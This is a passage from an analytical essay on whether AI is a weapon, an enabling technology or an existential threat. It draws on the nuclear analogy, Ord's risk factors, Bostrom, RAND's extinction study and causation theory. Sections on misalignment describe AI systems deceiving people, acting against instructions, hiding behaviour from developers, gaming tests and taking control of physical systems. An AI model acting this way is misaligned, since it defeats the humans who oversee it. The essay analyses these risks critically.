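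Here the model did the combining. A developer can train a model to recognise a request like that one far more easily than a request for an email about a deadline. The request alone still doesn't establish its purpose, since these engineers were testing their own product and a thief could have typed the same words. A company that hosts a model can recover some of the missing context later by looking at the hundreds of requests one account has made, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging each request as it comes. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer.

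### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The similarities cited most often are that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have both good and harmful uses, matter a great deal to national strategy, and could transform the world. Often the main justification for the comparison is the scale of the possible harm, for which nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent.

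Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in familiar ways. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is general-purpose software. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, but private companies lead in AI. AI changes faster and is harder for inspectors to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has made countries agree about its dangers.

Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology are not much alike. In the Baruch Plan, put to the United Nations after the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Some scholars infer that countries will not accept an AI treaty that freezes a rival's lead, which seems reasonable whether or not AI resembles uranium. However, the review can't show how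 widely the comparison is accepted, because Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear case to give advice about AI, and people who think the comparison worthless would seldom write one.

Klyman and Piliero (*AI and the A-bomb*, 2024) think the most important flaw in the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is that nuclear technology has a line between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so the United States can help other countries with nuclear energy if they agree not to do either. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such line, because the same system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

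Yet the line between civilian and military nuclear material is also drawn along a continuous process, enrichment, and it works because inspectors can measure how enriched the material is. Drawing a line for AI is difficult partly because nobody has a comparable measurement for models. That obstacle is less permanent than the lack of any boundary, since developers might find better tests, although the chemistry of drugs and poisons will still overlap.

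Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that having even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world, whereas the military value of AI, like that of the combustion engine, depends on how well it performs. They also see no AI equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have already taken many into China, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse chips.

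Horowitz and Kahn write that AI is "not a weapon at all", and that it is only one of several things that could help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction. Having more people with physics doctorates would also help, and governments don't regulate doctorates like weapons. The comparison works well for a state with a weapons programme, which can train its own physicists, but it is less convincing for a lone attacker. A doctorate takes years, and most physicists would refuse to help with a massacre, but anyone can copy an open-weight model in an afternoon and strip out its refusals.

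Nuclear weapons are also an odd example of weapons in general. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that governments directly oversee an unusually large share of the nuclear weapons supply chain. Most military technology comes from an open industrial base, with some secret knowledge in the last few steps of production. Comparing AI with the atomic bomb therefore exaggerates the gap between general-purpose technologies and weapons. The way most military technology is produced also suggests a compromise that Patel could probably accept, in which governments guard the last steps and leave the rest of the industry open. That compromise is possible only if the dangerous part of AI can be separated from the rest.

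### Dangerous capabilities inside a general technology

Critics of the view can accept that AI as a whole is general-purpose and still insist that a few of its capabilities are dangerous enough to guard. Their best example is Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to an early version, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company thought the model too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, and had found a bug that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

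So Anthropic could name the dangerous capability precisely, but it withheld the whole model. The American government ran into the same difficulty in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and the company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

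The government's concern was apparently much narrower than the order. Fable 5 had safeguards limiting its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way to bypass them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

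Both sides can cite this episode. It supports the critics because companies and officials do single out particular capabilities, and Anthropic had put a safeguard around this one. But a suspected flaw in that safeguard led to every customer losing access to two entire models for more than two weeks. A rule can target one capability only as far as a safeguard can separate it from the others, and once officials stop trusting the safeguard, they can do little except restrict the whole model.

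Narayanan and Kapoor would add that separating the capability may not be desirable. Software companies need the same skill to find their own flaws before attackers do, and Google has built language models into its tools for testing open-source software. If developers removed the skill from their models, defenders would lose it, while determined attackers could train their own models. This is a strong argument against deleting the capability, but not against controlling who gets it first. Anthropic first gave access to companies such as Microsoft and Apple, whose software is widely used. Patel's conclusion doesn't account for this kind of restriction, which is much less than a takeover of AI but, unlike a ban on destructive uses, limits a capability before anybody has misused it.

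### People whom a ban does not deter

A ban works mainly by threatening punishment, so it deters people who have something to lose. That includes companies and most criminals, but not an attacker who expects to die. Mass murder is already illegal everywhere, and a further law against committing it with AI would not deter such an attacker.

Patel could reply that every ban has this gap. There have always been some poisoners the law couldn't deter, and no free society has nationalised the chemical industry because of them. But if AI gives such people the skill that most of them have lacked, as Amodei expects, the gap will widen even though the law hasn't changed.

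Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer, because their defences don't rely on fear of punishment. A mail filter stops a message even if the sender doesn't fear prison, and a supplier who checks customers can refuse to sell dangerous materials to someone who doesn't care about being caught. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same approach for biological weapons. They write that information about these weapons is widely available online, and that bioterrorism is therefore no more an AI risk than an internet risk. That conclusion holds only while AI adds little to what people can find with a search engine. If it adds a lot, the defences they recommend are still useful, but they have to be much better than they are now.

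Sometimes the law fails to deter the government. Patel wants legislation to stop the state from building an AI surveillance system, but his essay also explains why he doesn't trust such legislation. The National Security Agency had legal authority to collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and according to Patel, it used that authority to justify collecting every phone record in America, with a secret court's approval.

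He hopes that laws and strong norms together will do better, as with the norm against using nuclear weapons in war that took hold after 1945. This is a strange precedent for his argument because governments also tightly controlled uranium and plutonium throughout that period, so nobody knows how well the norm would have held on its own.

### Time to adapt

The weapons in Patel's third premise were developed over more than a century, and societies usually made rules for them after seeing the damage. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If AI develops much faster than industry did, governments may face several such weapons before they have written rules for the first.

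Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI will also spread slowly. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from building products that use it, and both from the spread of those products through the economy, which they expect to take decades. They cite electricity as a precedent. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it. They see a similar pattern in generative AI, which 40 percent of American adults used in August 2024 but which accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. They admit that if adoption were very fast, regulators might be unable to step in before it was too late.

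Patel can't use this reply, because he expects AI to advance quickly. He thinks AIs will make up 99 percent of the workforce, including the army and the government, within twenty years. He also calculates that having an AI model watch all of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units of data a model processes) per frame, and a price of ten cents per million tokens. He believes a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, so the cost would fall to $300 million two years later. A legislature that took a decade to agree on a surveillance law would therefore act far too late.

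Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the economy will adopt AI slowly, attackers may not. Safety tests, regulators, staff training and old computer systems delay adoption at a hospital or a bank. An attacker has none of these problems and can put up with a tool that fails nine times out of ten. The same delays apply when the hospital tries to improve its defences, so slow adoption could favour the attacker.

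Some defences avoid this problem because one company can install them for everybody, as when an email provider improves its filter or a browser maker fixes a flaw. Restricting Mythos was supposed to give companies time for this kind of work. In his interview with Huang, Patel described the plan as holding the model back for a month while American companies repaired their software.

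## Whether an enabling technology can itself be an existential threat

AI could be dangerous even if Paul Scharre and Dwarkesh Patel are right that it is not a weapon, just as an asteroid can be. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could end humanity, covers the prospect of even more devastating weapons. It also covers accidents and unintended consequences, such as technology speeding up environmental damage until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

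*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome, along with extinction and irreversible collapse. People would survive, perhaps in comfort, but they would lose their influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way of regaining it.

A technology might lead to an existential catastrophe by making another danger more likely, or by doing small amounts of damage in ordinary use that eventually add up to a catastrophe. AI might also cause one by acting on its own.

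### Raising the risk of something else

Toby Ord's main example of an existential risk factor is a war between great powers. Humanity could probably recover from the war itself, but the countries fighting it might use weapons of mass destruction or develop worse ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guessed that a tenth of this would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes his conclusion that great-power war effectively poses "more than a percentage point of existential risk", which is more than most of the specific dangers in his book pose.

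Ord also gives a mathematical definition. Let X be an existential catastrophe, and let f measure some factor F, such as the probability of a great-power war. The lowest value of f that people could achieve is f_min, its present value is f_sq (for "status quo"), and the highest value it could reach is f_max. The contribution of F to existential risk is then

Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

or how much the total risk would fall if people reduced the factor as far as they could. Ord calls the gap between the risk at f_max and the risk at f_sq the "danger" of F, since it measures how much worse things could get.

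Suppose that a new technology makes each great power fear that the other could disarm it in a surprise attack, and that this raises the chance of war over the next century from 20 to 25 percent. Suppose also that an existential catastrophe has a 2 percent chance if there is a war and a 0.1 percent chance if there isn't. (All these numbers are invented.) The total risk before and after the technology arrives is:

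- Before: 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 0.48%
- After: 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.1% = 0.575%

The technology has added 0.095 percentage points, or roughly one chance in a thousand, without destroying anything itself. That is an increase of about a fifth, but nobody has good estimates of the numbers needed to judge whether it is a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05 and 2 percent, a fortyfold range.

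AI could plausibly work like the technology in the example. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if governments believe advanced AI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to start a war before a rival gets it, even if the belief is false. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) endorses Heather Roff's concern about the idea of an AI arms race. It argues that AI systems that already existed in 2022 could raise existential risk in this way, without anything close to human-level intelligence. However, it traces the causal links without estimating their strength, and it deliberately says little about how AI might reduce the same risks. It therefore gives good reasons to think that AI affects existential risk, but it can't establish whether the overall effect is an increase.

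*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the distinction between risks and risk factors may not mean much. If war makes catastrophe more likely, learning that a catastrophe happened also makes it more likely that there was a war, so probability alone doesn't distinguish the two. The order of events doesn't reliably distinguish them either. If a pandemic killed most of humanity and a war then destroyed what remained of civilisation, the war would be the direct cause, although people usually list pandemics as risks and wars as risk factors.

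One reply to the post is that this difficulty applies to causation in general. A person who pushes a sofa causes it to move, even though the equation relating force to acceleration doesn't specify which causes the other. Ord's formula needs the same causal reading, in which f_min describes what would happen if somebody lowered the factor. Otherwise conferences on nuclear war would count as a risk factor, because people hold more of them when war looks likely.

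### Ordinary use that adds up

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity gets far better at preventive policing and global governance. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but said nobody should be confident it is false.

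In Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, physicists discover that anyone can release nuclear energy with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. A few people among billions would want to destroy a city, so cities would soon start to disappear. In his "worse global warming" case, the climate is much more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is. Nobody wants to wreck it, but people keep driving and heating their homes because each person gets the full benefit and does only a tiny share of the damage.

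"Easy nukes" are weapons, so that scenario belongs with Bill Joy's and Dario Amodei's worries about destructive power in the hands of individuals. The "worse global warming" scenario shows how a technology could devastate the world without being a weapon or having a single malicious user. It also requires different remedies, because the police can look for the few people who want to blow up a city, but they have no comparable suspects when the harm comes from everybody's cars. For easy nukes, Bostrom considers surveillance thorough enough to stop almost anyone in time, which is close to the use of AI that Patel most wants to ban.

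Bostrom's hypothesis is about "devastation", though, which can fall short of existential catastrophe. He defines it as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word "catastrophic" for disasters that affect about a tenth of humanity but allow an eventual recovery. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold could belong in that category, since Europe recovered after the Black Death killed a third of its people.

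Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how recovery might fail. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI ends humanity or its prospects, with accumulative risk, in which AI contributes to manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust and economic instability. Each of these is survivable, but together they weaken the institutions that people would need in a crisis. Eventually a shock that a healthier society could have withstood causes a permanent collapse, although the shock itself explains very little of the outcome.

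The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Today's AI Threat* says that AI looks more like a nuclear winter than a nuclear attack, because in a nuclear winter the damage comes from uncertain, complex disruptions to global systems. The comparison helps explain how harm spreads, but a nuclear winter begins with nuclear war, whereas accumulative risk from AI need not begin with anything people would recognise as a disaster.

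The idea that small harms could add up to collapse is hard to test. Societies often repair one problem before the next arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices plunged within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. New curbs followed, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast. Small harms can add up to collapse only if they arrive faster than people can respond, or damage the ability to respond.

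The flash crash was an easy case, because everybody noticed it the same day and prices soon recovered. Nobody can pause a slow loss of trust in elections or news, and people who no longer agree on what is happening will find it harder to agree on a remedy. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. But they admit that neither AI capability nor society's capacity has an agreed measure, and that existing safeguards might still be adequate when the gap is growing. The idea of accumulative risk is coherent, and parts of it are already visible, but nobody has shown that they are adding up to anything irreversible.

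Small steps could also permanently disempower humanity without any collapse. Competition might push companies, armies and governments to hand over one decision after another to AI systems. A firm that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as a separate danger from misalignment, since it can happen even if every system does exactly what its users ask. Delegation is harmless while people can still take the decisions back, but they could lose that ability well before anyone tries to use it.

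### A technology that acts by itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think there may be no time for gradual decline. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

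The argument starts with how developers make a modern AI model. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they understand this process much better than the result. A model may therefore acquire drives that produced good scores in training but are not what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured a taste for sweet food because such food contained energy. Humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might pursue something that went along with helpfulness in training but diverges from it once the AI has more options.

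A superintelligence with such drives could harm people without hating them. Resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, and people use up resources and might try to switch the AI off or build a rival to it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, but they expect that it would, just as an amateur playing the best chess program can't predict its moves but can predict the result. They also think humanity would get only one attempt. Engineers made aircraft and reactors safer by studying accidents, but a failure with superintelligence would leave no one alive to study it.

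If an AI system could destroy humanity by pursuing a goal, AI is an existential threat whether or not it is a weapon. This argument doesn't extend to electricity or industrial chemistry, because neither pursues goals.

The early steps of the argument have more evidence behind them than the later ones. Developers have already seen AI agents deceive people and act against instructions, which fits the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the intended behaviour. But those agents couldn't have taken over the world, and misbehaving in a test is very different from wanting to take over. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even if power would help an AI with most goals, it doesn't follow that every capable AI will seek it. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because developers can inspect a model partway through training and correct it, which wasn't possible with evolution. However,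 a sufficiently clever model might learn to hide what developers are looking for.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. An asteroid strike is unlikely in any given century but isn't speculative in this sense, since asteroids have hit the Earth before. They also doubt that anyone would give a dangerously misaligned system enough power to do much damage. They argue that a system would first have to perform well in less important roles, and one that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail there.

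One of their own examples shows a weakness in this reply, which is that a system can pass every early test for the wrong reason. Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant the doctor had already spotted the problem. This kind of failure would be even harder to catch in a model that, unlike the sepsis tool, understood it was being tested and tried to pass.

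However, hospitals discovered the failure and could stop using the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to keep discovering such failures in time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to come from a system that nobody can withdraw. The sepsis case doesn't show who is right. It is fair to call such a decisive failure "speculative", as long as nobody takes that to mean "improbable".

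### Whether anything could kill everyone

Even a hostile superintelligence would need a physical way to kill people, and humans are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a study of whether any method could cause human extinction. The study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2025, and Vermeer described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

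His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everybody, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction unless every human being died. They then looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, which are commonly regarded as existential dangers.

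Nuclear weapons ranked as the least threatening of the three. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Diseases were more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999 percent would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The remaining difficulty would be reaching communities that cut themselves off.

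Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not do this, because people could move towards the poles.

These results fit badly with the idea that weapons are the things to fear, because nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction, while the products of ordinary chemical factories might. But Vermeer says that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident. His team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after society collapsed.

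The first of those requirements is too strict. People have wiped out many species without any such goal, usually because they wanted the land. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would treat humans in much the same way. A machine with the goal of covering the Earth with factories might release the gases Vermeer worries about because it had no use for a habitable climate. The other three requirements look sound and are hard to meet. For example, an AI that still depended on human engineers to keep its power stations running would lose its power without them.

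*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the research group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND began with how an AI might kill everyone instead of how it might take control. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands' other nine million or so inhabitants soon came under occupation. The paper argues that an AI would likewise take control first, with comparatively few deaths. It could then cause extinction over any length of time and by any method, not just the three RAND examined.

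This is a good objection to treating the difficulty of immediate extermination as the main obstacle. But the Netherlands is an awkward example of permanent loss of control, because the occupation ended after five years, when outside armies defeated Germany. The Observatory's argument requires an AI that controls the whole planet at once, leaving nobody outside to rescue it, and Rotterdam provides no evidence about how hard that would be. The Dutch also surrendered to an invading army already in the country, and an AI would first have to acquire an equivalent force.

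The point about unknown methods is harder to assess. A superintelligence might well think of a method that three people at RAND did not, but the same reply would defeat any such finding, whichever methods a study ruled out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people mostly describe extinction from AI in vague terms, with few concrete accounts of how today's systems would become a catastrophic threat. The chess comparison doesn't provide such an account. An amateur can be sure of losing to a chess program because the rules are fixed and the program has a long record of beating people. There is no record of superintelligences fighting humanity, and in the real world the weaker side can sometimes avoid the contest.

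### When the label is informative

Ord sets no minimum increase in risk for something to count as a risk factor. Science made nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI possible, so it must be one of the largest risk factors. Education trains the scientists, yet Ord thinks education is probably a "security factor", something that lowers existential risk. If both claims are true, calling something a risk factor conveys little until somebody estimates its net effect.

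Ord can reply that his formula measures how much a factor matters, and that he expects only a few to matter a lot. That defends the concept of a risk factor, but it doesn't justify calling every risk factor an "existential threat", which most people would take to mean that they should try to stop the technology itself.

A stricter test would call a technology an existential threat only if someone can name a realistic change to it, or to how people use it, that would substantially lower total existential risk. The estimate of that reduction should account for any risks the technology helps to prevent, and it should come with an explanation of how the harm would happen and why humanity would not recover. One percentage point over a century is a reasonable threshold for "substantially", since that is roughly the risk Ord attributes to great-power war.

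Science fails this test. Nobody has a realistic plan for doing without it, and humanity needs it to deflect asteroids and make vaccines. The hypothetical technology that raised the chance of war fails too. Banning it would cut the total risk from 0.575 to 0.48 percent. Halving the chance that a war becomes an existential catastrophe, from 2 to 1 percent, would cut the total risk to 0.325 percent, even with the technology still in use. "Risk factor" therefore describes the technology better than "existential threat", which would direct attention to the less effective remedy.

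Industrial chemistry as a whole does not qualify as an existential threat either. Deliberately producing enormous quantities of the greenhouse gases RAND discusses might qualify, if anyone were likely to attempt it. The label would then apply only to a few substances, not to the rest of the industry.

For AI, the answer depends mostly on the risk from misalignment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, not building superintelligence would remove most of the existential risk humanity faces. Superintelligence would then count as an existential threat, though spam filters and translation software still would not. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, not building superintelligence would prevent little or nothing, and drastic measures to control AI would make matters worse. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for calling AI an existential threat. Ord gave unaligned AI a one-in-ten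 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century. According to Scientific American, forecasters often put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. One respondent in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thought that disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not.

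Accumulative risk is the hardest case for the test. Removing any single harm on Kasirzadeh's list might make almost no difference, so a regulator who checked the harms one at a time could clear them all even if they were fatal together. The test has to cover changes that affect many of these harms at once, such as slowing the rate at which governments and companies hand decisions to AI.

A technology that counts as an existential threat might still be worth having. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *total existential risk* credits Ord with observing that AI could bring humanity closer to fulfilling its potential while also endangering it. Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. His argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. If a cure is delayed by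 ten years, the people waiting for it lose a great deal and some die, but humanity can still have the cure afterwards.

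## How much of a mass killing can be traced to an enabling technology

Unlike an existential catastrophe, mass killings have happened many times, often with the help of technologies that nobody designed to kill. For a few of these technologies, researchers have tried to estimate how many more people died or took part in the killing as a result.

The natural method is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The counterfactual share of a harm is

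(H_with − H_without) / H_with

where H_with is the harm that occurred with the technology in use, and H_without is the harm that would have occurred without it. If 1,000 people died and 900 of them would have died anyway, the technology's share is 10 percent. Toby Ord's formula for existential risk factors makes a similar subtraction, but with the probability of a future catastrophe in place of actual deaths.

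The Hiroshima bomb could not have been built without uranium, so uranium's share of the deaths is 100 percent. Electricity's share is also 100 percent, because the Y-12 plant could not have enriched the uranium without it. The same goes for the bomb itself, the aircraft that carried it and the order to drop it. These shares add up to several hundred percent because each one describes the effect of removing a single thing and leaving the rest in place.

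The counterfactual share can't separate weapons from enabling technologies, even when it allows for substitutes. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries, and they might have done the same to Hiroshima. If such a raid would have killed half as many people, the bomb's share and electricity's share both fall to 50 percent. A weapon's share can even be zero. If two gunmen shoot the same person at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, removing one gun would not have prevented the death.

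The share of harm attributable to a technology is still useful for measuring how much the technology adds. If a technology multiplies the amount of harm by r, its share is 1 − 1/r. If AI doubles or triples an attacker's chance of success with a biological weapon, its share of any successful attacks is between a half and two thirds, however small the original chance was. Dario Amodei thinks AI had perhaps already increased the chance by this much in some respects by mid-2025.

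### Causes and background conditions

Hardly anyone lists electricity among the causes of Hiroshima's destruction, even though all of the destruction can be traced to it. The philosopher John Mackie's explanation for this kind of omission, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, was that people pick out causes against background conditions they take for granted. A fire investigator blames a faulty wire and doesn't mention oxygen, because the houses that didn't burn had oxygen too. In a laboratory that is supposed to be free of oxygen, the same investigator would blame the leak that let it in.

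Electricity can also be either a cause or part of the background. German power stations were part of the background for a Berlin family with a reading lamp, but Allied planners in the Second World War saw them as a cause of German weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2021) write in *Engines of Power* that the planners made electricity one of their highest bombing priorities because so much of German industry ran on it. It later became a lower priority, and an official American survey concluded that systematic attacks on the power supply would have crippled Germany's war production.

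So whether people call electricity a background condition depends more on what they expect and what they can change than on electricity itself. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the interventionist account of causation, on which one thing causes another if a suitable experiment that changed the first would also change the second, or at least its probability. Both the bomb and the power supply are causes by this definition, so any important causal difference between them must lie in what kind of cause each one is.

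### Stability, proportionality and specificity

James Woodward, a philosopher of science who helped to develop the interventionist account, has described three respects in which causes differ.

Stability is how well a causal connection holds when circumstances change. Smoking causes lung cancer across diets, environments and social groups, so that connection is fairly stable. A nuclear explosion over a city kills people under any government and in any season. Electricity's connection to mass death is less stable, because electricity contributes only if somebody also knows the physics, has the uranium, is at war and is willing to use the bomb.

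Counting the steps between a technology and a harm is a crude way to judge how much of the harm can be traced to the technology, because the likelihood that a step will fail matters far more than the number of steps. A bullet kills in steps: it pierces the heart, blood stops reaching the brain, and the brain fails. Each step follows almost regardless of circumstances. Ten steps that each have a 99 percent chance of success give about a 90 percent chance overall, while three steps with a 10 percent chance each give one in a thousand.

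Proportionality means describing a cause at the right level of detail. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, saying that it pecked a tile because the tile was scarlet is too specific, since it would also have pecked a crimson one. "Electricity destroyed Hiroshima" is too broad. American households could have used twice or half as much electricity without affecting Hiroshima, so "the power supply to Oak Ridge" is a better description of the cause. Similarly, "AI caused the cyberattack" is too broad if the attacker used only a model's ability to find software flaws.

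Specificity has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The first is how many kinds of effect a cause has, which is few for a bomb and thousands for electricity. The second is how finely the cause controls its effect. A radio's tuning dial gives finer control than its power switch because it selects among many stations instead of just turning the sound on or off. Biologists make a similar distinction between causes that merely permit a process and causes that instruct it. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, gives the example of a protein that acts as a switch, triggering the formation of an entire body part without contributing any of the detail.

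Electricity made the bombing of Hiroshima possible, but the crew's aim determined which city was hit. Changing the voltage at the Y-12 uranium plant could not have redirected the bomb to another city.

Woodward worked out these distinctions largely for biology, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. An AI model has about as many kinds of effect as electricity. But a power company delivers the same current to a hospital and a bomb factory, whereas a model tailors its help to each request, so a request about a vaccine gets a different answer from one about a virus. AI is therefore general like electricity but can also instruct, so it doesn't fit either pattern neatly.

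How much a model contributes to a mass killing can depend on what the user already knows. A novice may get steps from the model that he could not have asked for by name, which can make the model the source of his plan. An expert who asks it to type up a procedure he already knows has made nearly all the choices himself, so the model is little more than a convenience that passes them along, like a telephone.

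### Ammonia

In October 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops can't use nitrogen gas directly. Haber's process combined the two gases over iron at high temperature and pressure, and Carl Bosch scaled it up for industry. Farmers use the ammonia as fertiliser. Chemical companies can also oxidise it to nitric acid, which they use to make TNT, nitroglycerine and other explosives.

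In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, Erisman and colleagues (2008) estimated that 44 percent of the world's population depended on fertiliser for its food in 2000, and 48 percent in 2008. The scientist Vaclav Smil had earlier estimated about 40 percent for the end of the twentieth century. Erisman and colleagues also linked ammonia synthesis to between 100 and 150 million deaths in armed conflicts during the twentieth century.

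Their food estimate is a counterfactual share of a benefit rather than a harm. They calculate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and they assume that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000 without additional nitrogen. A rough calculation from these figures comes close to their result. Raising 1.9 by 20 percent gives 2.28 people per hectare, which leaves 2.02 of the 4.3, or 47 percent, attributable to nitrogen. If other improvements would have raised productivity by 50 percent, nitrogen's share drops to 34 percent.

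Nobody can observe what those other improvements would have been. A world without synthetic fertiliser would probably also have differed in diet as well as yields. Meat takes more nitrogen to produce than crops do, and people in rich countries eat a lot of it, so some of the fertiliser supports their diet rather than keeping people alive. If people had eaten less meat, the same fields might have fed more of them than the estimate allows.

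Erisman and colleagues linked all deaths in armed conflict to ammonia, on the ground that the world's ammunition now depends on the Haber process. As a counterfactual share, this would be 100 percent, meaning that nobody would have died in those wars without the process. But many people in wars die of hunger or disease, and armies killed on a large scale before 1908 with explosives made from natural nitrates.

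The total is also uncertain. The only source given for it is an online atlas by Matthew White. According to the Polynational War Memorial, a website that compiles war statistics, White put military and collateral deaths in the twentieth century at 64 million. *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts in the 20th Century* reaches about 231 million by counting everyone "killed or allowed to die by human decision", including people who died in labour camps and in famines caused by governments. A larger total isn't necessarily wrong, but the more of these deaths it includes, the smaller the share that can be traced to explosives.

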